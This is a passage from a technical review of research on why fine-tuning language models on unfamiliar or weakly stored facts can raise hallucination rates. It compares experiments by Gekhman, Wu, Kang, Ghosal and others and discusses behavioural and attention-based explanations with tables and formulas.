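Training on MaybeKnown examples, which are facts that the base model recalls only with some prompts, gave the highest accuracy, at 43.6%. Training on HighlyKnown examples, the best-known facts, gave 40.5%. Nearly all of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was about 10 points higher, while accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely fell. Training on MaybeKnown facts apparently helps the model recall similar facts.

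This counts against a strict version of the style-and-format hypothesis. All the single-category sets used the same simple format, so if tuning taught only format, the choice of facts should hardly have mattered. Gekhman and colleagues still agree that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, but they argue that tuning also affects how well the model can use that knowledge.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same categories to two other models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B. They tuned both on MaybeKnown examples only, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Tuning raised accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen and from 31.6% to 39.2% for Llama. Fine-tuning on suitable facts can therefore improve recall over the base model.

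Even this training made the models forget some things. Qwen no longer gave any correct greedy answers to 3,192 (9%) of the 34,426 questions that were HighlyKnown to it before tuning. Llama no longer gave any to 381 (1%) of its 34,739. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because no HighlyKnown question fell that far when Li and colleagues tested an untuned model twice. Some forgetting evidently happens without any unfamiliar facts in the training data, so a fair estimate of the harm from unfamiliar facts has to account for it.

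### Long answers written by people

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their short questions differ greatly from the data developers use to train assistants, and that they did not mix in examples of other tasks. Wu and colleagues came closer to ordinary instruction tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on LFRQA, whose long answers cover fields such as finance, biomedicine and technology. They then tested the models on two unseen tasks: writing biographies and describing the entities in WildHalu.

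Their method, UNITcut, removes the quarter of the training claims with the highest CCP uncertainty scores. GPT-4o then joins the remaining claims into a fluent answer, under instructions to use all of them and add nothing. If all of an answer's claims are removed, the new answer is an apology with no information. Answers that lose no claims stay the same.

Wu and colleagues trained each model for 3 epochs on the original answers, and separately on the cut ones. They did this with 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% of LFRQA, both alone and combined with LIMA. The table shows the results for all of LFRQA. A model with an informativeness score of 50 would be as informative as one tuned on LIMA alone.

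| Model and training data | Precision, biographies | Precision, WildHalu | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.15 → 70.54 | 73.77 → 88.87 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.81 → 64.26 | 73.04 → 86.11 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.55 → 54.40 | 80.60 → 83.05 | 47.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.58 → 49.90 | 79.82 → 82.98 | 36.3 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

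Precision rose by 1 to 21 points in all 32 comparisons across the two models, eight data mixes and two tests. The comparisons overlap, since they reuse the same models and much of the same data, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be noise. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for Qwen, so higher precision does not always come with less detail.

The gains varied with the amount of data in a way that is harder to explain. On biographies, Llama gained about 3 points from the cut when it trained on a tenth of LFRQA and about 20 when it trained on all of it, as one would expect if unfamiliar claims do cumulative harm. But Qwen gained 14 points on a tenth of the data and only 5 on the full set. Its precision after training on the original answers also rose with more data, from 41% to 50%. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are more vulnerable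 because they meet more unfamiliar knowledge. That may explain why Llama gained more on the full data, but not why Qwen's precision was lowest after training on a small share of the original answers.

### What else the cut changed

The gains in precision do not all have to come from removing unfamiliar facts, because UNITcut changes the training answers in other ways too.

Removing unfamiliar claims from the training answers makes them shorter. A model trained on answers with a quarter of the claims missing will probably write shorter answers too, and Min and colleagues found that precision tends to fall towards the end of a long response. Suppose a model writes 20 claims about a person, and 7 of the first 10 are true but only 3 of the last 10. Its precision is 50%. If tuning teaches it to stop after 10 claims, its precision rises to 70%, although its knowledge hasn't changed. Llama's loss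 of informativeness fits this explanation, although the judge was told to disregard length.

Results with LIMA suggest the same. Adding LIMA's original answers to LFRQA lowered precision in all 16 comparisons, and it made Llama's answers more informative every time. But LIMA is a small dataset with few requests for information. Its answers are more than five times as long as those in LFRQA, so the model may have learned mainly to write longer answers. The extra detail would then bring more errors, even if LIMA's facts were familiar to the model.

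The apologies could also teach the model to decline requests about obscure people, which would raise average precision on the remaining answers. Wu and colleagues do not report how many training answers became apologies. GPT-4o's rewriting also replaced some human prose with machine prose, which may separately affect what the model learns.

A stricter control would delete a random quarter of the claims and have GPT-4o rewrite those answers too. If precision rose just as much, familiarity would not be the reason. Becker and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of familiarity by varying the share of known claims. The safest reading of Wu and colleagues' experiment alone is that cutting uncertain claims makes a model's long answers more precise, and that an unknown part of this gain comes from saying less.

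### The dispute over training length

Gekhman and colleagues found that Unknown examples did little harm with early stopping, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. Wu and colleagues present their findings as a disagreement with that result, reporting harm after only 3 epochs.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models for one epoch on short questions from the dataset that Gekhman and colleagues used. To measure familiarity, they had each base model complete every fact many times in 21 wordings, then sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions. They scored each tuned model by its average accuracy over the five levels.

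Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, and 57.5% after training on 1,920 facts that it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time. On the test facts that the base model knew best, accuracy was 83.5% after training on the never-completed facts and 93.2% after training on the best-known facts. The larger Llama-3-70B also did worse on these test facts after training on the never-completed facts, scoring 72.1% compared with 89.8%. Training on never-completed facts also reduced accuracy on 14 topics that the training data did not cover.

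So one epoch of training on unfamiliar facts can be enough to reduce accuracy, even when the answers are short. Ye and colleagues did not remove the unfamiliar facts from a mixed training set, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a lack of useful examples. But Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 never-completed facts than after training on 240, even though the larger set had no fewer familiar examples. Longer training probably explains part of that decline, because accuracy peaked at 240 examples regardless of how familiar the facts were.

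Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these experiments because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the size of the training set and the batch size (the number of examples per update). The published settings give the following total numbers of updates.

| Training run | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Times the model saw each fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, early stopping | 6,142 | 128 | 5–10 | 240–480 | 5–10 |
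| Gekhman and colleagues, full run | 6,142 | 128 | 50 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Wu and colleagues, all of LFRQA | 14,016 | 32 | 3 | about 1,310 | 3 |
| Wu and colleagues, a tenth of LFRQA | about 1,400 | 32 | 3 | about 130 | 3 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,920 | 8 | 1 | 240 | 1 |

Training for 3 epochs on all of LFRQA takes more updates than the run Gekhman and colleagues stopped early. This resolves some of the conflict, though comparing updates is also inexact because the models and batch sizes differ. It can't resolve all of it, because the run on a tenth of LFRQA was short by any count, and cutting the uncertain claims still raised precision on biographies by 3 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen.

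A better explanation is that the two teams measured different failures. In Gekhman and colleagues' short-answer tests, the model forgot facts it already knew as it memorised new ones over many repetitions. Wu and colleagues let the model decide how much to say, so its precision can fall without it forgetting anything if it makes more claims that it is unsure of. A model can learn to make such claims from the style of the training answers long before it memorises their content, and three exposures to a rare fact are probably too few to memorise it reliably.

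The two results are then compatible, but Ye and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with them. Their models saw each fact only once and still did worse on facts they had known well. Small batches may be part of the reason, because each update reflected only eight examples. Gekhman and colleagues also mention that an experiment by Mengjie Ren and others, which used multiple-choice questions and fairly short runs, agreed with their own results. The claim that unfamiliar facts are harmless early in training therefore seems to hold for one setup, not in general.

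The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because Gekhman and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the test, which almost guarantees that they stopped before serious damage. A developer who tunes a model on many tasks at once can't do this so easily because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, each task may have its own best stopping point.

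### Comparisons with the base model

Wu and colleagues compare tuned models only with each other. Their results show that training on the original answers produces less precise models than training on the cut ones. They don't show whether either set made the model less truthful than it was before tuning. Several groups have compared released base models with their tuned versions. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, since the two versions differ in everything the developer did after pre-training, but they do show whether the tuned versions are less truthful overall.

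Khalil and Mourad (2026) report the largest drop in accuracy in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*. They gave the model unfinished sentences to complete with the areas of 100 places, such as the Russian lake Vygozero. For each wording, they sampled 8 to 12 answers and counted the most common one as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. The base version of Gemma-3-27b got 88% right. The tuned version got 58% with the same kind of prompt and 59% through its chat interface, so an unsuitable prompt does not seem to be the cause.

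The loss varied greatly between models. Accuracy with the completion prompt fell from 72% to 32% for Gemma-3-12b, but only from 72% to 64% for Gemma-2-27b and from 71% to 66% for Mistral-Nemo. On a wider set of questions about borders, stock exchanges, awards and places of death as well as areas and seating capacities, the tuned version scored 0.085 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 for both Gemma-3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral-Nemo and no lower for Gemma-2-27b. Instruction tuning evidently does not have to reduce recall much, and the details of each developer's training matter.

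Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma-3-27b forgot facts, because the share of places for which at least one sampled answer gave the correct area fell from 95% to 69%. This is suggestive, but a tuned model that varies its answers less would show the same decline without having forgotten any facts.

Other comparisons favour the tuned models. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested whether models could recall whole lists of facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular choreography award. Instruction tuning substantially improved recall in all three pairs of models they compared, even though the base models were given solved examples to follow. However, the questions mostly concern popular subjects, and the main score depends partly on formatting the list properly, which instruction tuning teaches. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark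 of statistical knowledge about populations, found that the tuned version did at least as well overall in every family of models. On several tasks only the base model scored zero, possibly because it failed to answer in a usable way.

An average can also hide forgetting when a model gains some answers and loses others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards. They used multiple-choice tests, where some of these changes are luck. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

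$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where *a* is the accuracy and *k* the number of options. The fraction estimates how many questions the untuned model guessed correctly, and the other factor is the chance of getting them wrong later. A model that scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after tuning would lose about 5% of the questions in this way, so Harmon and colleagues subtract that amount from the observed losses.

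Models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families showed low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, alongside substantial gains in mathematics. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. Most of these questions are not about especially rare facts, and a multiple-choice test can miss the loss of an answer that the model can still pick out from the options. The loss could well be larger on obscure facts when the model has to produce the answer itself.

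## The view that models learn to answer beyond what they know

According to the behaviour account, models invent answers because they learn by imitating people who know more than the models do. A historian who knows when a church was built gives the year. A model trained on that answer learns to give a year too, whether or not it has stored the right one.

### The argument from imitation

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, made the argument before ChatGPT existed. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce an expert's demonstrations as closely as possible, and instruction tuning is one form of it. The expert often acts on information that the model lacks. If *h* stands for this missing information and *x* for the expert's next words, the best the model can do is to average over the possibilities:

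$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, according to the probability the model assigns it, and then writing as if the model had observed that value.

Suppose the historian's answers always give a year and never express doubt. Based on the rest of the text, the model gives 1840 a probability of 0.4, and 1850 and 1860 a probability of 0.3 each. The best imitation gives one of these years in the historian's confident tone. Even if the probabilities are well calibrated, a sampled answer is right only 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). The model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, but the user sees only a single year. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the output distinguishes a guess from a stored fact.

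The same problem arises when the expert is better than the model at working something out. If a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, a model that imitates them will use one just as rarely, although it needs one more often. Conversely, a model that can recall more than the expert learns to look up things it could have recalled.

Gao thought this was already happening in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned from ordinary text. Base models also imitate writers who know more than the models do, so on this argument they can invent facts before any instruction tuning. Tuning would make the problem worse by training the model to answer almost every question confidently.

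John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about it teaches the model to output what it knows. If the graph doesn't contain "Solo", training on a question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches the model to answer without knowing, even though the training answer is correct. The model learns to withhold information when an annotator writes "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model could answer.

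Yoav Goldberg (2023) spelled out the reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a note that credits Schulman's talk. He limits the claim to requests that rely on the model's own knowledge, which excludes creative writing and tasks that come with a text, such as summarising. If the model doesn't know a training answer, it can either memorise that question and answer or learn something more general. Goldberg considers memorising harmless but not very useful. Developers want the model to generalise, but the general lesson here is to make something up. Annotators can't avoid such examples, because they don't know what the model knows.

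Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. It shows that inventing answers is one way to fit the training data, but not that a model will learn this instead of memorising, or that the effect is large. Readers raised two objections in comments on the note:

- OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, showed fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. However, those results concerned details that the model added when working from a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument excludes.
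- If fine-tuning updates all the parameters, the model can simply store the new fact, as it does in pre-training. This is true of the training question itself. But storing the name of one film does not help with a question about another, and the habit of answering might still carry over. Nor is pre-training clearly free of the problem, if Gao is right about GPT-3.

The argument has changed little since then. In 2026, Becker and colleagues also argued that training on facts the base model lacks rewards "valid-looking answers under uncertainty".

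### Small models trained on larger models' answers

The expert answers used for tuning can also come from a larger model. In 2023, many groups cheaply tuned small open models on the output of OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca was the best-known example. Schulman predicted that such models would hallucinate more, since the larger model's answers would contain facts that the smaller one had never stored.

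In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied this practice by tuning LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. Models trained on varied conversations soon sounded like ChatGPT. The share of outputs that GPT-4 classified as authoritative in tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% or 99% after tuning. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But when the team asked that model how one machine-learning method improves on another, it gave a tidy list of differences that was entirely wrong.

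The team also measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

These scores are weaker evidence for the behaviour account than they look. The score requires an exact match, so it penalises chatty answers, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to the difference between conversational training data and the tests. The models also improved when ChatGPT's answers had the right format, although some of those answers probably contained facts that LLaMA lacked. The score also doesn't penalise guessing, so guessing more often can raise it but not lower it. A proper test has to count wrong answers and refusals separately.

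Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, did this with trivia questions. They put each question to LLaMA 7B and set the training answer to the correct one if the model produced it, and to "I don't know" otherwise. They made a second training set the same way with LLaMA 13B, which contains more knowledge, and tuned the 7B model on each set. The table gives the 7B model's average results on about 17,500 new questions over one to five epochs of training.

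| 7B model tuned on | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on its own knowledge | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| Answers based on the 13B model's knowledge | 45% | 9% | 47% |

Wrong answers more than doubled, which Wee and Baghdadi take as confirmation, but correct answers rose too. The 7B model attempted about 1,570 more questions after training on the larger model's answers, and got about half of the extra ones right. When it trained on its own answers, 91% of its attempts were right. So it had become more willing to answer where its knowledge was poor. The cause is less clear, because the 13B model's training set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know". A model might answer more often just because it saw fewer refusals, regardless of which questions had been refused.

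Later experiments avoid that problem by keeping the number of claims per training example constant. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a team from the University of Washington and Stanford further tuned three small chat models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They compared tuning on Wikipedia text with tuning on text that each model had written itself. To select claims, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true.

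Mistral-7B's biographies had a factual precision of 54.9% after training on the Wikipedia text. Precision rose to 66.9% when the team used the probe to select claims from the same kind of text. Training on claims from Mistral's own writing that passed the probe gave 76.6%, even though some of those claims were false. The biographies averaged 10 or 11 claims in all three cases, and refusal rates were between 27% and 32%, so shorter answers or extra refusals cannot explain most of the gain. Selecting Wikipedia claims with the probe also raised precision by 6 to 30 points in the seven other comparisons the team could make.

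Whether a training claim fits what the model knows can apparently matter more than whether it is true, as the behaviour account predicts. However, a probe may favour kinds of claim that are easy to get right, such as a person's nationality, over kinds that are often wrong, such as dates. The model might then learn to write about easier subjects without getting better at judging what it knows. All three models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not show how a base model would respond.

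### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues made the account more precise. The base model already has useful links between a familiar question and its answer, and fine-tuning can build on them. It has few such links for an unfamiliar question, so it is slow to learn the correct answer. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the best such strategy a "blind guess", a single distribution over answers that the model uses for every unfamiliar question.

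Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which charges the model −ln *P* for a training answer to which it gives probability *P*. Suppose there are *n* unfamiliar examples and a share *q*(*y*) of them have the answer *y*. If the model uses the same distribution *P* for all of them, its total loss is

$$L(P)=-n\sum_y q(y)\ln P(y)=n\left[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)\right]$$

*H*(*q*) is the entropy of the answers, which measures how varied they are, and the model cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *P* is from *q*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best blind guess is therefore to give each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples.

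If half of the unfamiliar examples in a multiple-choice set have the answer B and half have C, spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D gives an average loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per example. Splitting it evenly between B and C reduces the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Putting 90% on B and 10% on C gives a loss of 1.20, so favouring one of the two letters is worse than matching their frequencies.

Even a blind guess depends partly on the question, because the model must first detect that the question is unfamiliar. The formula fits multiple-choice tests better than open questions, since a model that followed it literally might answer a "who" question with a place name. In practice, a model can presumably recognise what kind of answer a question needs and guess within that kind, so the same derivation applies to each kind of question separately.

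Gao argues that the model invents an answer from its own beliefs about the missing information. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that it instead makes a blind guess based on the answers to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Researchers can test this hypothesis by changing only those answers.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, which they trained with LoRA. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they counted a question as unfamiliar if its unfamiliarity score was above 0.36, meaning the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in both halves. In the other, the answers to the familiar examples were still spread evenly, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones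 were half B and half C.

Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly spread answers approached 25% for each letter, and those of the other model approached 50% for B and 50% for C. If that model had learned only how often each letter was the answer in its training set, its predictions would have approached 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D.

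For TriviaQA, the team counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. They compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
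| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | "I don't know" about equally often at every level of familiarity |

The random placement is the control that Wee and Baghdadi's experiment lacked. Since the number of refusals in the training data was the same, the difference must come from which questions they were attached to. The model evidently has some internal sign of whether a question is familiar, and fine-tuning can link that sign to a refusal or to an attempted answer. When the refusals are random, familiarity no longer predicts them, so using that sign doesn't help the model fit the training data.

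This is the best direct evidence for the behaviour account. Training a model on correct answers to questions it could not answer taught it to give wrong answers to other questions it could not answer. Changing only those training answers changed the result. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning and when they trained models to grade answers.

The fallback also appears in longer answers. The team trained the model on the first sentences of Wikipedia articles about books and films, then asked it about other titles. For *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*, the model wrote a plausible account of Gandalf visiting Bilbo Baggins. For *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, it invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The amount of detail stayed about the same while the accuracy fell.

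The experiments do not show that the habit spreads to unseen tasks, because the test questions came from the same sources as the training questions. The drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues observed on new kinds of question may suggest that it does, but the drop could have other causes. Kang and colleagues also point out that their theory describes wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real ones are partly familiar. A model may know that someone was a chemist but not where they studied, and the theory does not predict how it will combine a stored fact with a guess.

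### Phrases borrowed from the training answers

If invented answers come from the fine-tuning data, some of them should be traceable to it. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, tried to trace them in Llama 2 models tuned on general collections of instructions and answers. Four experts marked phrases in the models' responses that were false or didn't help answer the request. About 72% of the marked phrases also occurred in the tuning data.

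When one model was asked about the largest and shortest words in English, part of its answer came from a training example about the longest basketball tournament and part from one about the smallest atom. Another model, asked what causes the northern lights, listed places to see them, which was the subject of a training example. Ghosh and colleagues count this true but useless answer as a hallucination, so they use the word more broadly than usual.

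The 72% figure is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary phrases can appear in a large dataset by chance. The experts also read the matching training examples and judged whether each was a likely source. For models whose parameters were all tuned, they linked 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases to a training example, usually one about a similar concept. For models tuned with LoRA, they linked only 13.9% of 500. People searching thousands of examples for a source will sometimes pick one that played no part, but this would affect both kinds of model, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

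In these results, the models borrowed phrases from examples about things related to the question, so their guesses were not entirely blind. The training method also seems to matter. Kang and colleagues saw models fall back on a type of answer even with LoRA, whereas models copied actual content mostly when training changed every parameter.

Ghosh and colleagues also noticed that models tuned on LIMA often began with correct information and then invented more to match the length and detail of the training answers. A model tuned on answers that GPT-4 had shortened scored higher for factuality and helpfulness but lower for depth. This fits the behaviour account, in which the model copies how much an expert says without having the knowledge to support it. But some of the improvement may have come from writing less.

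### Why lost facts are harder to explain

The behaviour account explains well why a tuned model invents a location for Benedict, which the base model could never place. It explains less well why a model would stop naming Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, because a habit of always answering does no harm when the model knows the answer. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models mostly kept answering familiar questions correctly.

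When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts, it lost many of the facts it had known best as it memorised the new ones. Because the loss came during memorisation, it counts against Goldberg's view that memorising a training answer is harmless and that the danger lies in what the model generalises.

The account could be extended to explain some of this loss. Every example in that training set was unfamiliar, so training did not reward the model for using what it had stored, and the model may have started guessing on familiar questions too. In Kang and colleagues' MMLU experiment, by contrast, half of the examples were familiar, so training rewarded distinguishing them from the unfamiliar ones. But the loss also occurred with training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, where this explanation is less convincing.

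*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes a more direct test. Models forgot much more about real cities after learning facts about invented places with realistic names than after learning as many facts about places labelled with random codes. If models lose facts because they learn to answer without knowing, both sets of unknown facts should have done similar damage. The result does not quite rule out a behavioural cause, since the model could have learned to guess only when it saw a code. But it does show that the habit of answering is not enough to explain the loss, because the kind of name matters too. The test counted only questions that the model had been able to answer before, so it does not test the behaviour account's explanation of invented answers.

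## The view that models learn to ignore the name in the question

The suppression account offers a reason why a model might get a fact wrong that it used to know. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about them, or it can give an answer that suits many people, such as "actor". Ghosal and colleagues call the generic answer a shortcut and argue that training on weakly stored facts strengthens it, because the model's faint memory of the person does little to help it predict the training answer. With enough of this training, the shortcut can override facts the model has stored.

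On this account, instruction tuning on a fact can do harm even if the fact appeared in the pre-training text. Schulman's argument was about facts that the model lacks altogether. Ghosal and colleagues think that how strongly the model stored a fact matters, so a true answer about a person mentioned only three times in the pre-training text may still be a bad training example.

### A model with one layer

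Ghosal and colleagues study the idea in a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. This model has only one attention layer, while large models have dozens, and it takes only two tokens as input. One token, *s*, stands for the subject, such as a person's name, and the other, $p_r$, stands for the form of the question, such as "What is this person's occupation?"

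Each token supplies a list of scores, one for every possible answer, and the model takes a weighted average of the two lists:

$$z=\alpha_s\,W_V\phi(s)+\alpha_p\,W_V\phi(p_r),\qquad \alpha_s+\alpha_p=1$$

Here φ turns a token into a vector, the matrix $W_V$ holds the stored associations, and the two α are the attention weights. The model gives the answer with the highest total in *z*. Fact salience is the score that the subject alone gives to the correct answer *a*:

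$$S(s,r,a)=\phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

Salience measures how strongly the model has stored a fact. Nobody knows how to calculate it in a large model, so Ghosal and colleagues use popularity as a stand-in. They justify this by proving that, after one pass through the pre-training data, a fact's salience in the small model is at least proportional to the number of times the fact appeared. The proof assumes that the parameters stay within fixed bounds and that the subject does not appear too often in other facts.

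Salience does not settle the answer by itself, because the attention weights determine how much it counts. Suppose there are only two occupations and the tokens give these scores:

| Token | Actor | Chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Question about occupation | 3 | 1 |
| Name of a famous chemist | 0 | 8 |
| Name of an obscure chemist | 0 | 3 |

With equal attention weights, the famous chemist gets 4.5 points for "chemist" and 1.5 for "actor", and the obscure chemist gets 2 and 1.5, so the model answers correctly for both. If the weight on the name falls to 0.25, the model is still right about the famous chemist, by 2.75 to 2.25. But the obscure chemist now gets 1.5 for "chemist" and 2.25 for "actor", so the model gives the wrong answer although $W_V$ has not changed. Ghosal and colleagues call this shift of weight from the name to the question attention imbalance.

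In general, the model is certain to answer wrongly when

$$\alpha_s\,S(s,r,a)<\alpha_p\,d$$

where *d* is the question token's highest score for any answer minus its score for the correct one. In the example *d* is 2, so the model gets the obscure chemist wrong once the weight on the name drops below 0.4, and the famous chemist wrong only below 0.2. Attention imbalance should therefore damage weakly stored facts first.

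### Why one example affects every name

Fine-tuning changes the attention weights as well as the stored associations. After a training example with the correct answer *a*, the update moves attention towards whichever token would have done more to correct the prediction. Ghosal and colleagues measure this with two quantities, subject relevance and relation relevance:

$$s_{\text{rel}}=(\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(s),\qquad p_{\text{rel}}=(\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(p_r)$$

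The vector *f* contains the probabilities that the model gave to all the answers, and φ(*a*) has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. Their difference is the model's error. The update to the matrix that controls attention, $W_{KQ}$, is then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{KQ}}\propto(s_{\text{rel}}-p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p_r)^\top-\phi(p_r)\phi(p_r)^\top\right)$$

If subject relevance is higher, attention moves to the name. If relation relevance is higher, it moves to the question.

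The experiments include two actors, Vanessa Angel, who is fairly well known, and Edwin Wallock, who is obscure. Suppose that "Vanessa Angel" favours "actor" over "chemist" by 6 points, "Edwin Wallock" favours it by 1 and the question token favours it by 2. Training on Angel's occupation moves attention to the name, because the name predicts the answer better than the question does, while training on Wallock's moves attention to the question.

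This affects other people because of how the model calculates the weights. For any subject *s′*, the weight on the name is

$$\alpha_{s'}=\frac{e^{k_{s'}}}{e^{k_{s'}}+e^{k_p}}$$

where $k_{s'}$ is the attention score of that name and $k_p$ is the score of the question token. The same $k_p$ appears in the calculation for every name. If both scores are 0, the name gets half of the attention. If training on Wallock raises $k_p$ by 1, the share falls to 27% for everyone whose occupation the model might be asked about, including people whom the training data never mentioned. Well-stored facts push $k_p$ down again, so a mixture of obscure and popular examples should do less harm than obscure examples alone.

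The formula also implies that an example's effect depends on its answer. If Wallock had been a chemist and the model had stored nothing about him, the question token would have favoured the wrong answer, and the update would have moved attention towards names. Under this formula, the most harmful examples are therefore weakly stored facts with common answers.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers one update to the attention of a one-layer model with one attention head, but not the changes that fine-tuning makes to the stored associations at the same time. The model has no feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers in ordinary transformers and are a likely place for facts to be stored. Its token vectors are fixed and at right angles to each other, so a change to one question token has no effect on another. The final token must also not depend on the subject. The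 proof that imbalance can hide knowledge further assumes that the model answers everything correctly with equal attention, that every answer appears in pre-training, and that the question token makes some answers more likely than others.

When Ghosal and colleagues trained such a model numerically, the weight on the question token rose towards 1 during fine-tuning, the weight on the name fell towards 0, and accuracy dropped steeply. So the mechanism works over many updates, at least in a model built to match the theory.

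Research on how models first learn facts gives this view some further support. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse a simplified attention layer that has to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens. They prove that the layer passes through a "hallucination" stage, in which it ignores the subject and gives each answer the probability that fits the relation. For a question about the capital of France, for instance, it spreads its probability over capitals in general. This happens because every example about a capital helps the model learn which answers are capitals, while only the examples about France help it learn that the answer is Paris. But the model they study starts with no knowledge, so their result shows that the shortcut of ignoring the subject is easy to learn, not that fine-tuning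 makes a model stop using facts it has already stored.

### Training on facts the model has already seen

Ghosal and colleagues pre-trained larger transformers on an artificial language in which each subject, relation and answer is a single token. This let them test the account without the limits of a one-layer model. Subjects followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. In fine-tuning, a new question token replaced each relation token, so the model had to learn to answer a new form of question. Every fact in the fine-tuning and test sets had appeared in pre-training.

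Accuracy was about 10 points higher after fine-tuning on the most popular subjects than after fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The gap remained even when the model could complete every fact in its original pre-training form, so missing knowledge can't explain it. The gap grew when the distribution of names was more uneven, and shrank when the distribution was more even or pre-training lasted longer. One would expect this if the harm comes from facts that appeared only a few times in pre-training.

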